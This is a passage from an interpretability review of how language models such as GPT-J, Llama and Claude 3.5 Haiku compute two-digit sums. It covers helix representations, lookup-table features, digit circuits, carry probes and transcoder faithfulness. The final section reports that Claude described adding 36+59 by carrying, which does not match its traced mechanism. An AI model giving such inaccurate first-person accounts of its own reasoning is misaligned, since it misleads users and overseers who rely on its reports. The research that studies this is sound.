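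The evidence is weaker for Llama3.1-8B. That model represents the operands on a helix, but the helix for the sum has less effect on its answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that its gated MLPs allow other methods. They add that even models that use the Clock algorithm may use other methods as well.

### GPT-J's mistakes

When GPT-J answers a sum with a wrong number, the number is ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. So in nearly three quarters of these mistakes, the last digit is right and the tens digit is off by one. This pattern suggests that the size estimate is too rough, as it would in 18L.

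Forgetting a carry could also make an answer ten too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether these mistakes were more common when the last digits added to more than ten, and found no significant difference. They say this falsifies the carry explanation, but that is too strong, because their test could have missed a small effect. Still, forgotten carries are unlikely to be the main cause, and can't explain the answers that are ten too high.

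The researchers' own explanation is that, in the final step, GPT-J's scores for the possible answers rise and fall with a period of ten, so the answers ten above and ten below the right one also score highly. The scores also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why wrong answers are more often too low than too high.

### Whether these are rival mechanisms

Finding wave-like number features in a model evidently doesn't settle whether it adds by an algorithm or by heuristics. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) places *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* in an "algorithmic" camp and *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* in an opposing "heuristic" camp, as their titles suggest. Yet it also lists a study by Zhou and colleagues, which found wave-like features, as evidence for heuristics.

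One reason is that a threshold turns a wave into a heuristic. For example, a wave with period 10 that peaks at 1 on numbers ending in 5 reaches only 0.81 on numbers ending in 4 or 6. A unit that takes this wave as input and has a threshold of 0.9 is therefore active only on numbers ending in 5, and its operand plot would look just like that of sum = _5.

In the same way, a unit that adds two such waves, one for each number, can act as a lookup-table feature such as _6 + _9. Ameisen and colleagues note that some of their important features have operand plots like those of Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons.

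Lookup-table features may even fill a gap in the Clock account. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how GPT-J gets from the helices for *a* and *b* to the helix for *a*+*b*. They suggest that it uses trigonometric identities such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos(*a*) cos(*b*) − sin(*a*) sin(*b*)

This requires multiplying something that depends on *a* by something that depends on *b*, but a single neuron in GPT-J can only add them and apply a threshold. A group of lookup-table features could do this together, each recognising a pair of digits and writing the position of their sum on the circle. Nobody has shown that GPT-J does this, and the lookup-table features come from other models, but the two accounts would fit together well.

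Feucht and colleagues give the most direct evidence of such a link, in Llama-3.1-8B. Their 28 addition neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Each neuron's output can be drawn as an arrow in the plane of that circle, and the arrows in a group add up to one that points at the answer. In their example, four hours after 18:00, the combined arrow on each circle points to the position of 22.

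Two of the neurons fit both descriptions especially well. One distinguishes sums of an even and an odd number, and the other distinguishes sums of two even numbers. Nikankin and colleagues would call these remainder heuristics, and on the helix they belong to the circle with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched both off, Llama gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

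On this evidence, the accounts mostly describe the same mechanism in different terms. The helix account describes the information, the heuristics account describes the neurons that use it, and the Claude graphs show the steps in order. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes another description, in which heuristic neurons are fragments of circuits that each handle one digit position.

### Where the accounts still differ

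Some of Claude's features don't fit the wave description. Ameisen and colleagues say that features for numbers starting with 9 or 95, for example, can't be described in Fourier terms. Between 0 and 99, a wave with period 100 and a high threshold could imitate "starts with 9" by being active from 90 to 99. But the wave would also be active from 190 to 199, while Claude's feature responds more strongly to 9 and to 900 to 999. That feature depends on how a number is written, which the helix doesn't represent.

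The accounts also differ on how general the method is. Adding angles works for every pair of digits in the same way, while a lookup table needs an entry for each pair. Two experiments could separate these possibilities:

- Researchers could suppress the units that respond to 6+9 and then test 37+58, which also makes 95. If the model uses a table, 37+58 should be largely unaffected. If it only rotates angles, the damage should spread to many other pairs.
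- They could train a small model on sums that never pair a 6 with a 9 in the last digits. A model that had learned to add angles should still get such sums right, whereas a model with a table would lack the entry.

The removal experiments so far suggest something between a table and broad rules. Switching off a heuristic does the most damage to the sums it applies to, as one would expect of a table, but the parity neurons in Llama affect a wide range of sums. A model could easily use both, with broad rules for properties such as parity and specific entries for pairs of digits.

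### Later work on number representations

Other models represent numbers with similar waves. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found the same frequencies in every model it surveyed, and that models' predictions tend to be more accurate when their number representations follow the waves more closely. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math represents size and parity in directions 88.8 degrees apart. Because the directions are nearly perpendicular, size can change with almost no effect on parity, and vice versa, as separate pathways require. They tested only the numbers 1 to 9.

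Feucht and colleagues also changed the waves directly. They trained probes for each period on plain sums, then used them in Llama to set the sum to a different number while the model answered questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers shifted as predicted, which strengthens the case for waves in the model where the Clock evidence was weakest. But they had to make the waves ten times as strong as usual, which they think suggests that the waves alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

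A model can also represent two numbers well without adding them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) used probes on Llama-3.2-1B at the position of the answer. In the plain version of the model, the probes recovered the last digit of the first number 87.0% of the time and that of the second 98.1% of the time, but they recovered the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. In a second version, labelled "aux", the figure for the sum rose to 84.8%, but the paper reports that even this better access to numerical information was not enough for the model to extend the rule stably.

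## Evidence on the tens digit and the carry from swapping activations

In the account of Claude, the tens digit comes from an estimate of the whole sum. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues argue that other models instead have a separate circuit for each digit position, so they solve 347+231 by working out 7+1, 4+3 and 3+2 in parallel.

The experiments used four models with public weights: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The first three write a three-digit number as a single token, so like Claude they need the whole answer by the end of one forward pass. Each prompt contained one solved sum followed by an unsolved one, in which two three-digit numbers add up to a three-digit answer. None of the sums needed a carry, except in one later test.

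### Choosing neurons for each digit

To find the neurons for a digit position, the researchers grouped 1,000 sums by the pair of digits in that position. For the units, 347+231 and 217+651 belong to the same group, because both involve 7+1. They then gave each MLP neuron a Fisher score, which compares how much its activity varies between groups with how much it varies within them:

*F* = Σ *n*(*c*) (*μ*(*c*) − *μ*)² / Σ *n*(*c*) *σ*²(*c*)

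Here *c* is a digit pair, *n*(*c*) is the number of sums with that pair, *μ*(*c*) and *σ*²(*c*) are the mean and variance of the neuron's activity on those sums, and *μ* is its mean activity over all the sums. The circuit for a position consists of the neurons whose scores there are above a threshold.

The thresholds for addition in Llama 3 8B were 0.6 for units, 0.5 for tens and 0.9 for hundreds. A score of *F* means that the digit pair accounts for *F*/(1+*F*) of the variation in a neuron's activity, so a neuron could be included in the units circuit even if the units digits explained only 37.5% of that variation. The rest may depend on the other digits.

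### Swapping one digit

The researchers then ran the model on one sum while replacing one circuit's activity at the last token with its activity on another sum. In their example, the model adds 347+231=578 with the units circuit's activity taken from 261+512=773. If that circuit controls only the units digit, the answer should be 573, which is what the model gives.

Swapping has an advantage over the suppression tests on Claude, which forced features to negative values that no prompt produces. Swapping gives every neuron a value it has on a real sum, although the combination of values may still be unusual.

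The table shows the results for addition in Llama 3 8B across 200 pairs of sums. The two sums in each pair have the same first number. The flip rate is how often the intended answer replaced the original as the model's top choice.

| Swapped circuit | Change in probability of the original answer | Change in probability of the intended answer | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| units | −78.9 points | +30.9 points | 51% |
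| tens | −57.3 points | +22.8 points | 33% |
| hundreds | −77.0 points | +45.6 points | 68.5% |

The intended answer gained more than any other mixture of digits from the two sums, and the same was true in Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B. The tens swap was the least successful of the three in both Llama models, but in OLMo it had the highest flip rate, at 54%. Baeumel and colleagues tried seven thresholds and reported the best one for each circuit, which probably inflates these figures a little.

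### How specific the circuits are

The three circuits together contain an average of 60.3% of the MLP neurons in each relevant layer of Llama 3 8B, or roughly 8,000 neurons, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only 200 per layer. Replacing so much of a layer's activity can show that it contains information about a digit, but gives little evidence of how the model computes that digit.

The circuits also overlap in what they control. The units swap raised the probability of answers that took both their tens and units digits from the other sum by 10.6 points, about a third of the gain for the intended answer. When the sums shared their second number instead of their first, this side effect was only 3.7 points. The researchers found almost no overlap between the circuits' neurons at thresholds of 0.7 or more, but they used lower thresholds for units and tens.

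A lot of probability also went to answers that are not mixtures of the two sums. In the units swap, the original answer lost 78.9 points and the seven other mixtures together gained 49.1, so about 30 points went elsewhere. For tens and hundreds, the figure is about 25. It would help to know whether these answers had the new units digit but a tens digit off by one, as can happen when a model combines a last digit with a rough size.

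### The carry test

Baeumel and colleagues then tried the swap with a sum that has a carry. In 347+231=578, they replaced the units activity with that from 347+415=762, where 7+5=12. The answer should be 582 if the units circuit also passes on the carry, and 572 if it supplies only the digit 2.

Across 200 pairs of this kind, the answer without the carry gained the most probability, and the answer with the carry gained much less. The pattern was the same for carries from the tens to the hundreds. The researchers concluded that the digit circuits are largely independent and that the model probably handles carries somewhere else.

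Their way of choosing neurons partly guarantees this result. They computed the Fisher scores on sums without carries, so a neuron that is active only when there is a carry would have scored close to zero. It would then have been left out of the units circuit, and the swap would not have included it. The test therefore shows that the neurons for the units digit don't carry, but not whether other neurons do.

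The result is also relevant to whether the model estimates the size of the sum, though *Modular Arithmetic* does not make that comparison. If the swap changes the last digit to 2 but leaves the size estimate at the old sum, 578, a model that picks the nearest number ending in 2 would answer 582, which is 4 away, rather than 572, which is 6 away. The model would then appear to carry even though it has no carry signal.

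Whether this happens depends on how much the changed digit increases. The table keeps 347+231 as the original sum and varies the final 1 of 231 in the other sum.

| New digit | Rise | Answer without the carry | Answer with the carry | Nearest to 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 570 | 580 | 580 |
| 5 | 4 | 572 | 582 | 582 |
| 6 | 5 | 573 | 583 | tie |
| 8 | 7 | 575 | 585 | 575 |

The answer with the carry exceeds the old sum by the rise in the digit, and the answer without the carry is ten less than the answer with it. The nearest-number rule therefore favours the carry when the digit rises by less than 5, and no carry when it rises by more than 5.

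If the researchers drew the digits evenly, about 42% of the pairs would fall on each side and the rest would tie. The rule would then produce the two kinds of answer about equally often, so the clear preference for no carry counts against it. But an average over all 200 pairs isn't enough to reject the rule. The model's estimate might be slightly below the true sum, for instance, or the swap might lower the estimate.

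Sorting the pairs by how much the digit rises would be a much better test. If the model estimates the size, answers with the carry should be more common than answers without it when the rise is small, and less common when the rise is large. If it computes each digit separately, answers without the carry should be more common for every size of rise.

The swaps without carries are less useful for this purpose because both accounts predict the same answer when the units digit changes by less than 5. This happens in about four out of five pairs if the digits are drawn evenly. The 573 example is a tie, since 573 and 583 are both 5 away from 578.

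### An exact tens digit or an estimated size

Both lines of research support the idea that each model works out the last digit separately. Swapping the units circuit in Llama 3 8B changed only the last digit in about half of the pairs. Similarly, suppressing the _6 feature in Claude changed its answer from 95 to 98.

The two accounts differ on the rest of the answer. In Claude's graph, overlapping size estimates narrow the sum to a range, whereas Baeumel and colleagues describe an exact calculation for each digit position.

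Their data can't distinguish a neuron for the hundreds digit from one for the rough size of the sum. If no column produces a carry, the hundreds digits add up to 9 exactly when the sum is between 900 and 999, so both neurons would respond to the same sums. A sum such as 450+460=910 would separate them, because its hundreds digits add up to only 8, but it needs a carry, and their data doesn't include sums with carries.

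The main conflict is over the tens digit. A neuron that responds to 4+3 in the tens column, whatever the hundreds, isn't estimating the size of the whole sum. The tens swap changed the tens digit and mostly left the hundreds alone, which is good evidence that these models have some separate representation of the tens digit.

The answer to 36+59, however, has no middle digit. Its tens digit comes first, where an estimate works well. Claude also has features such as sum = _95 that represent the last two digits together. Similar features in Llama might explain why the units swap sometimes changes the tens as well. Claude could plausibly use more exact features for the middle digits of a longer number, but the published graph for 36+59 can't show this.

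### Models that write one digit at a time

Gemma 2 9B has a different task because it reads and writes numbers one digit per token. After "347+231=" it only has to produce the 5. It can work out the 7 and the 8 in later forward passes, when it can also read the digits it has already written.

Baeumel and colleagues found circuits that fit this. When Gemma writes the first digit, the hundreds circuit contains 70–90% of the neurons per layer from layer 28 onwards. The tens circuit is large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrinks. There is no units circuit. Swapping the hundreds circuit changed the first digit very reliably, but the researchers call this test somewhat trivial because it replaces most of the neurons.

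The tens circuit probably checks for a carry. The answer to 347+281 begins with 6, not 5, because 4+8 is more than 9, so the model has to use the tens digits before it writes the hundreds digit. The tens digits alone aren't always enough. In 347+253=600, they add up to only 9, and the carry into the hundreds starts in the units.

A model like Gemma therefore has to anticipate carries, but it never has to combine a last digit with a size estimate in a single pass. We can infer little about Claude from evidence that such a model works digit by digit, because Claude produces 95 all at once.

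### Later searches for a carry

Several groups have looked directly for a carry signal. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan trained linear probes on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using three-digit sums. From about layer 19 onward, the probes predicted almost perfectly whether there was a carry in the units, tens or hundreds.

This doesn't show that the model computes a carry, because the probe can compute it in one step if the last digits of both numbers are available at the final token. The probe's accuracy began to rise around layer 14, close to the layers where Baeumel and colleagues saw information about the two numbers arrive in the base version of Llama 3 8B.

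A stronger test copies a supposed carry from one sum to another. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, includes such a test on sums of up to two digits. If a model stores the carry somewhere, copying "no carry" from 30+47 into 17+25 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

Their most successful method, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation of the model's activity to find directions that have the desired effect when copied. In Llama 3.1 8B, it produced the expected answer at most 65% of the time at any layer. On a multiple-choice task, the same method controlled which answer position the model chose up to 91% of the time. Results for Gemma 2 2B were at chance. Mueller and colleagues say that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form that rotations can't find.

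More flexible methods have not settled the question. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a nonlinear method that did better than the original on several tasks but again reached only 65% for the carry. They warn that highly flexible methods can find features that the model doesn't have.

The carry is an example of this problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation and found what looked like a working carry in Llama 3.1 8B. When they examined it at layer 20, they found that the map had joined two unrelated directions. One separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other moved the model's answer up or down by ten. Copying the first therefore also changed the second.

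Removing both directions reduced accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. The model evidently doesn't depend on this supposed carry, although Sutter and colleagues note that other parts of a model can make up for a missing part. They could also link the carry direction to changes other than ten, which is hard to explain if it were a real carry.

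A direction that moves the answer by exactly ten is what we would expect if the model combined a fixed last digit with an adjustable size estimate, because changing the estimate could then move the answer only in steps of ten. But this only weakly supports the account of how Claude adds, since the researchers could also steer the answer by other amounts.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, also found that carries were easier to read than to control. Probes could read carries from Olmo 3 7B, but swapping activations between the problems in 64 pairs with opposite carries never produced the complete answer that a changed carry implies. A trained method did so in at most 12.5% of cases. These problems were often longer than sums answered in one pass, and the model could write out its reasoning. Dalton takes the failure to adjust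 carries, including in the digit circuits, as a reason to doubt that such circuits capture what a model does.

Transformers can learn to carry. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes small models, trained from scratch on 5- to 15-digit problems, that compute explicit carry values for each column and combine them. But their training data contained extra examples with long chains of carries, and training on ordinary text puts much less pressure on a model to handle such chains.

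The carry itself may also be an estimate. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the answer one digit at a time. They define a "carry potential" as the total of the columns to the right, measured in units of the current column. For the hundreds digit of 123+392+136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so the carry potential is 1.4+0.11=1.51. Rounding down gives the carry, 1.

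At the model's final layer, states with the same column total lay along a path ordered by this potential, and mistakes clustered between the stable points on these paths. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the potential with noise and then rounds it, so it makes mistakes mainly when the potential is close to a whole number. On this view, the same calculation can involve both an exact digit for each column and an estimate of size. For 36+59, the potential at the tens digit would be 1.5, far from a whole number, but Wen and colleagues did not test sums this short.

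## Whether the lookup-table features belong to Claude or to the tool

The studies of open models give good evidence for add features and sum features, but less for lookup-table features such as _6 + _9. The evidence that Claude adds last digits from a memorised table comes mainly from the transcoder. The transcoder's graph describes a replacement model, which could reach 95 by steps that Claude doesn't take.

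Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder could reproduce the MLP outputs perfectly on its training text and still have learned a different function, which would give different results on unfamiliar inputs. To reduce this risk, they trained theirs on a broad range of text and made it match the MLP output at every layer, not just the final answer.

### How closely the replacement matches the model

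The table gives their figures for the largest transcoder of each model. For the last two rows, they disturbed the original model and its local replacement model in the same way, then compared how the activity inside each changed.

| Measure | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18L |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 21.7% | about 11.5% |
| Active features per token | about 235 | 88 |
| Cosine similarity, one layer after a disturbance | – | about 0.8 |
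| Normalised squared error, one layer after a disturbance | – | about 0.4 |

On average over ordinary text, Haiku's features miss about a fifth of what its MLP layers output. The error on short sums could be higher or lower.

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. A value of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. An appendix gives a wider range of about 0.6 to 0.8. The agreement gets worse over later layers. The direction drifts gradually, but the size of the change can become very inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the normalisation factors, which stay frozen in the replacement model but not in the original.

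This matters for addition because the last-digit pathway has several links, and the graph is probably more reliable for each link than for the whole chain.

Another test compared the effects predicted by the graphs with measured effects. The researchers switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how much later features changed. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly by size. Few pairs of features had a large predicted influence and no measured effect. But the test ignored whether a feature's activity rose or fell, and some of the agreement is automatic because direct effects almost have to match the graph. The researchers don't say which model the 0.72 comes from.

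We therefore can't tell from the published figures how faithful Haiku's replacement model is in general. The clearest evidence that Haiku responds as its graphs predict comes from suppression tests on individual prompts, including 36+59.

The disturbance tests also froze attention in both models, so they don't measure how a disturbance changes where attention goes. If attention helped combine 36 and 59, the graph would show only ordinary edges from each number's features.

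### Why sparse training could produce a table

Training penalises a transcoder for active features but not for features it stores and seldom uses. A table of last digits takes up very few of a transcoder's millions of features, and only one entry has to be active for any sum.

Representing digits as waves on a circle takes more feature activity than a lookup table does. A circle has two axes, and because a feature's activity can't be negative, covering both directions on each axis takes four features. On the circle with period 10, two of the four would be active for eight of the ten digits. The penalty therefore favours a table even if Claude itself uses a circle.

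The form of the transcoder's features also favours a lookup table, because the parallelogram constraint prevents a single feature from detecting "the sum ends in 5" in one step. A gated neuron like those in Llama might detect such sums directly, but a transcoder trained to imitate it would need several narrower features, such as _6 + _9 and _7 + _8, each writing "ends in 5" to the residual stream.

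Ameisen and colleagues attribute lookup-table features to the architecture that the model and the transcoder share. But even if that architecture constrains Claude's own neurons, the intermediate step doesn't have to be a lookup table.

Transcoder features can also be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew.

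The _6 + _9 feature might similarly be one piece of something broader. The researchers trained Haiku transcoders with 300,000 to 30 million features, so they could compare the operand plots at each size. If smaller transcoders merged _6 + _9 with neighbouring pairs such as _6 + _8, the division into separate pairs would probably come from the tool. If the same pairs appeared at every size, they would more likely belong to Claude.

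### A transcoder that memorised a data point

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example in which a transcoder learns something that its model does not. The model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, so that −0.4 becomes 0.4. It uses two units for each number:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learned the same two units for each number.

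Olah then repeated one list in the training data. It had 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. When this list made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that activated on the whole list and produced the whole answer. The ordinary features for those three places shifted so they were no longer active on it.

The model treats the repeated list like any other, so the transcoder had learned a mechanism that the model doesn't use. It did so because one active feature could replace three, making its activations sparser. Such features appeared only when the data contained a repeated list and training penalised activity.

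Common sums could have the same effect on Claude's transcoder. But a feature that had memorised one sum would fill only one or two cells of its operand plot, whereas the _6 + _9 feature fills a grid that covers numbers of every size. Repetition could explain that grid only if the repeated item were the pair of last digits, which many different sums share. The toy model doesn't test this kind of repetition.

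Olah also tried to fix the problem by penalising the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's. A layer's Jacobian records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The penalty removed the memorised feature, though some of the ordinary features remained slightly off. Olah calls the work very preliminary and warns that matching the Jacobian exactly may be undesirable in a real model, where superposition blurs it. Still, training a transcoder for Haiku with this penalty would be a good check on the lookup-table features.

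### A transcoder that skipped a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives a closer parallel to the problem with addition. It uses a hand-built model, so the model's exact workings are known. The model takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and determines whether the first two differ from each other and the last two do too. The first MLP layer detects the differences, and the second combines the results.

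They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features produced all of the output by acting as a lookup table. Four of them responded to the four inputs whose answer is yes, and the other four responded to cases where one of the pairs matched. A transcoder confined to single layers kept the two steps separate.

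The sparsity penalty explains the shortcut. The penalty depends on the combined length of all the lists of numbers that a feature writes, so a feature that writes equally strongly to four layers adds only about twice as much to it as one that writes to a single layer. Four separate features would add about four times as much. Letting an early feature write the final result therefore adds less to the penalty than activating another feature later.

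In this example, the tool produced a table that the model did not have. The researchers caution that such tables may be impractical for problems with many more inputs, but 100 pairs of last digits would be easy to store.

The graph for 36+59 doesn't look completely collapsed, though. In the toy example, the first-layer features wrote the result and no later feature was active. In Haiku, _6 + _9 feeds sum = _5, which feeds sum = _95. The transcoder may have skipped steps between the digits and sum = _5, but it kept some later steps.

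The researchers also found signs of the problem in real language models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the two kinds of transcoder led to different explanations of how the model recites the MIT software licence. The cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation, while the single-layer graph combined some memorised features with general ones for lists of verbs.

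Steering the verb features also changed the form of the verb in a licence the researchers had made up, so these features probably reflect something the model does. But nobody knows Gemma's true mechanism, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer graph could be correct.

For addition, the natural comparison is a graph from each kind of transcoder for the same sum. Ameisen and colleagues published such a pair for "5 + 3 =", but that answer has only one digit, so the pair can't show whether the last digit and the rough size have separate pathways. A pair for 36+59 would be more useful. If _6 + _9 appeared in both graphs, skipped layers probably wouldn't explain it. The sparsity penalty still could, because both kinds of transcoder use one.

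### Many features or one curve

Haiku itself has narrow features that together describe a continuous quantity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how it breaks lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the line contains. They found that the model represents character counts on curved manifolds, which are smooth shapes with few dimensions, such as curves or surfaces. Families of sparse features divide these shapes into pieces. The researchers compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

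The rough-size features for addition could work the same way. A feature such as sum ~92 would mark one stretch of a curve that represents the size of the sum, and neighbouring features would mark overlapping stretches. The last-digit features could mark points on a circle, as in the helix account.

Olah treats this as a problem of simplicity, which he distinguishes from faithfulness. If many separate features approximate a curve accurately, the explanation is true but longer than necessary. Ameisen and colleagues likewise say their features are not guaranteed to be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

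Whether the features belong to Claude or to the tool seems to matter little for rough size, since an estimate of about 92 means much the same whether it comes from a separate feature or from a position on a curve. It matters more for last digits, because if Claude finds them by adding angles, the claim that it has memorised the one-digit sums could be false even if every lookup-table feature accurately describes its activity.

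### What the suppression tests can settle

Steering these features changes Claude's own answers, which is the best reply to the objection. If Claude used nothing corresponding to _6 + _9, suppressing that feature should not have changed the last digit so reliably. The tests on 36+59 and on the journal citation make it unlikely that the last-digit pathway is an artifact of the transcoder.

The lookup-table features don't show that Claude has a separate unit for each pair of digits. Replacing _6 + _9 with _9 + _9 in a citation changed the last digit from 5 to 8, but this could also happen if Claude has no table and represents the last digit on a circle. The _6 + _9 feature would then write the position of 5 on the circle, and the _9 + _9 feature would write the position of 8.

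The neuron studies support other parts of the account. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to properties of one operand and of the result. They didn't use a transcoder, so a transcoder can't have created those patterns. But neither they nor Feucht and colleagues found clear lookup-table neurons for plain sums.

The evidence for two pathways is therefore stronger than the evidence for a table inside one of them.

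### Automatic labels for addition graphs

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried to automate the slow work of grouping features into supernodes. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with single-layer transcoders. GPT-5 mini wrote a short description of each feature from five text examples and the tokens that the feature most promotes or suppresses. It then sorted the descriptions into groups and named each group.

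In 97 of 100 cases, the method found a group for the unstated step in questions such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", where that step is Texas.

On about 200 sums of two- and three-digit numbers, it found almost nothing about how the model adds. In another use, a language model classified the names of all 1,885 groups.

| What the name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
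| Tokens in the prompt, such as particular digits or the plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| Writing a number | 542 | 29% |
| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

These results are weak evidence against the two pathways, because the labelling method would probably have missed them even if they were there. Even Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled addition features before they used operand plots, which GPT-5 mini didn't have. GPT-5 mini also had no information about which layer or token position a feature came from, or which features influenced which others.

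The instructions made precise labels even harder by limiting group names to five words and asking for everyday vocabulary. The label "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" would take ten words. The instructions also barred GPT-5 mini from forming groups based on the shape of tokens, which may have discouraged names such as "ends in 9".

Another reason is that Gemma, like the larger Gemma 2 9B, writes numbers one digit per token. The graph for "114+405=" therefore covers only the 5 at the start of 519, and the graph for "60+90=" covers only the 1 at the start of 150. The model doesn't need the last digit of the answer yet, so a last-digit pathway might not appear in these graphs.

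The tokens don't explain why rough size was missing too. To write the first digit of 150, Gemma must at least determine that the sum is 100 or more. Patel and colleagues report no step for size in either of the two graphs they show, and vague labels are the more likely reason. They conclude that the labels are too coarse to capture the structure found in earlier work.

The groups still did well on standard automatic tests of labels. Given the description of a group and ten features, a language model picked out the one that belonged to the group 87% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A label can evidently identify a group without explaining what the group does. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that automatic labels also often miss the role that features play in character counting.

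A fairer test would give Gemma the prompt "36+59=9", so that the next token should be 5, and trace that last digit. The labelling model would also need to see each feature's operand plot. If it still found no groups for pairs of digits or for sums ending in 5, that would be real evidence that Gemma adds differently.

### Graphs made of neurons

Researchers can also build a graph directly from neurons, without training a transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They tested it on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely.

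That is about as few units as they needed with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activity into sparse features. The result depends on measuring each neuron before the MLP layer mixes the neurons' outputs. Circuits built from the mixed outputs were about 100 times larger.

Arora and colleagues also repeated a case from Lindsey and colleagues, in which the model must name the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer. Their method still freezes attention and normalisation when calculating which neurons matter, but it checks the resulting circuits on the original model and needs no error nodes.

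But neurons are harder to label. On the questions about capitals, Patel and colleagues' method placed only 21.6% of neurons in groups, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features.

A neuron graph of 36+59 in Llama would be a good test of where the lookup table comes from. The method uses no transcoder or sparsity penalty, so nothing in it would favour narrow units. The parallelogram constraint doesn't apply to Llama's gated neurons either. If the graph still contained separate neurons for pairs such as 6+9, the table would have to come from the model.

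## How Claude says it added, and what that shows

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had added. They first asked for 36+59 in one word, and Claude answered 95. When they asked how it got that, Claude said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens (3+5+1=9) to get 95. This is the method taught in school, and it doesn't match the graph for 36+59.

The graph for Claude's answer in this conversation contains the same addition features as the graph for "calc: 36+59=", so the researchers had examined how Claude computed the sum it was explaining. They report no graph for the explanation itself, so it is much less clear how Claude produced that text.

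The table compares the account with the graph.

| Claude's account | The traced mechanism |
|---|---|
| 6+9=15 | _6 + _9 leads to "the sum ends in 5"; no box represents 15 |
| carried the 1 | no box represents a carry |
| 3+5+1=9 | no box adds the tens digits |
| no mention of rough size | the magnitude pathway estimates the whole sum |

The first line of Claude's account is partly right, because Claude does combine the 6 with the 9. The carry is the most striking difference between the account and what the model does, but the evidence that the model doesn't carry is only moderately strong. The account also leaves out the estimate of rough size. This omission is better evidence that the account is wrong, because the suppression tests directly support the pathway that estimates size.

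### Two skills learned in different ways

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude can add but has no "metacognitive" insight into how it does so. They attribute this to how Claude learned to add and how it learned to explain addition.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights after each prediction to make the correct next token more likely. If the text contains "36+59=95", the adjustment favours any internal process that leads to 95. When people explain addition, they write out the steps, which usually include carrying. By learning to predict such explanations, a model learns to write them, whatever process it uses for its own sums.

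In its summary for general readers, Anthropic is more cautious, writing that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its strategies and that this "may reflect" the two kinds of learning. The caution is justified because neither publication tests the idea.

A test could use a sum that people tend to explain without carrying, such as 99+47, which many would explain by adding 100 to 47 and taking away 1. If Claude imitates written explanations, it should describe this shortcut for 99+47 and carrying for 36+59, even if the graphs for both sums contain the same two pathways. If its explanations depend on its own mechanism, they should change only when the mechanism does.

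### What a single question can show

The published evidence is one exchange with one model. Lindsey and colleagues don't say how many times they asked or whether they tried other wordings. Claude would probably give a similar answer most of the time, but it would take repeated trials to learn how often it describes carrying, or whether it ever mentions an estimate.

The question "How did you get that?" is also ambiguous. It can be a request for a justification, and carrying is a good one because the user can check each step. The user's request for a brief answer also favours a familiar method over an unusual one. Still, Claude wrote in the first person and past tense that it had carried the 1, which is inaccurate as a report of what happened, even if the reply is helpful.

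The ambiguity matters more for the claim that Claude lacks insight. A model may give the standard explanation by default and still be able to give a better one when asked differently. The researchers could have asked Claude whether it estimated the size of the sum separately from the last digit, or offered it several descriptions in random order and counted how often it chose the right one.

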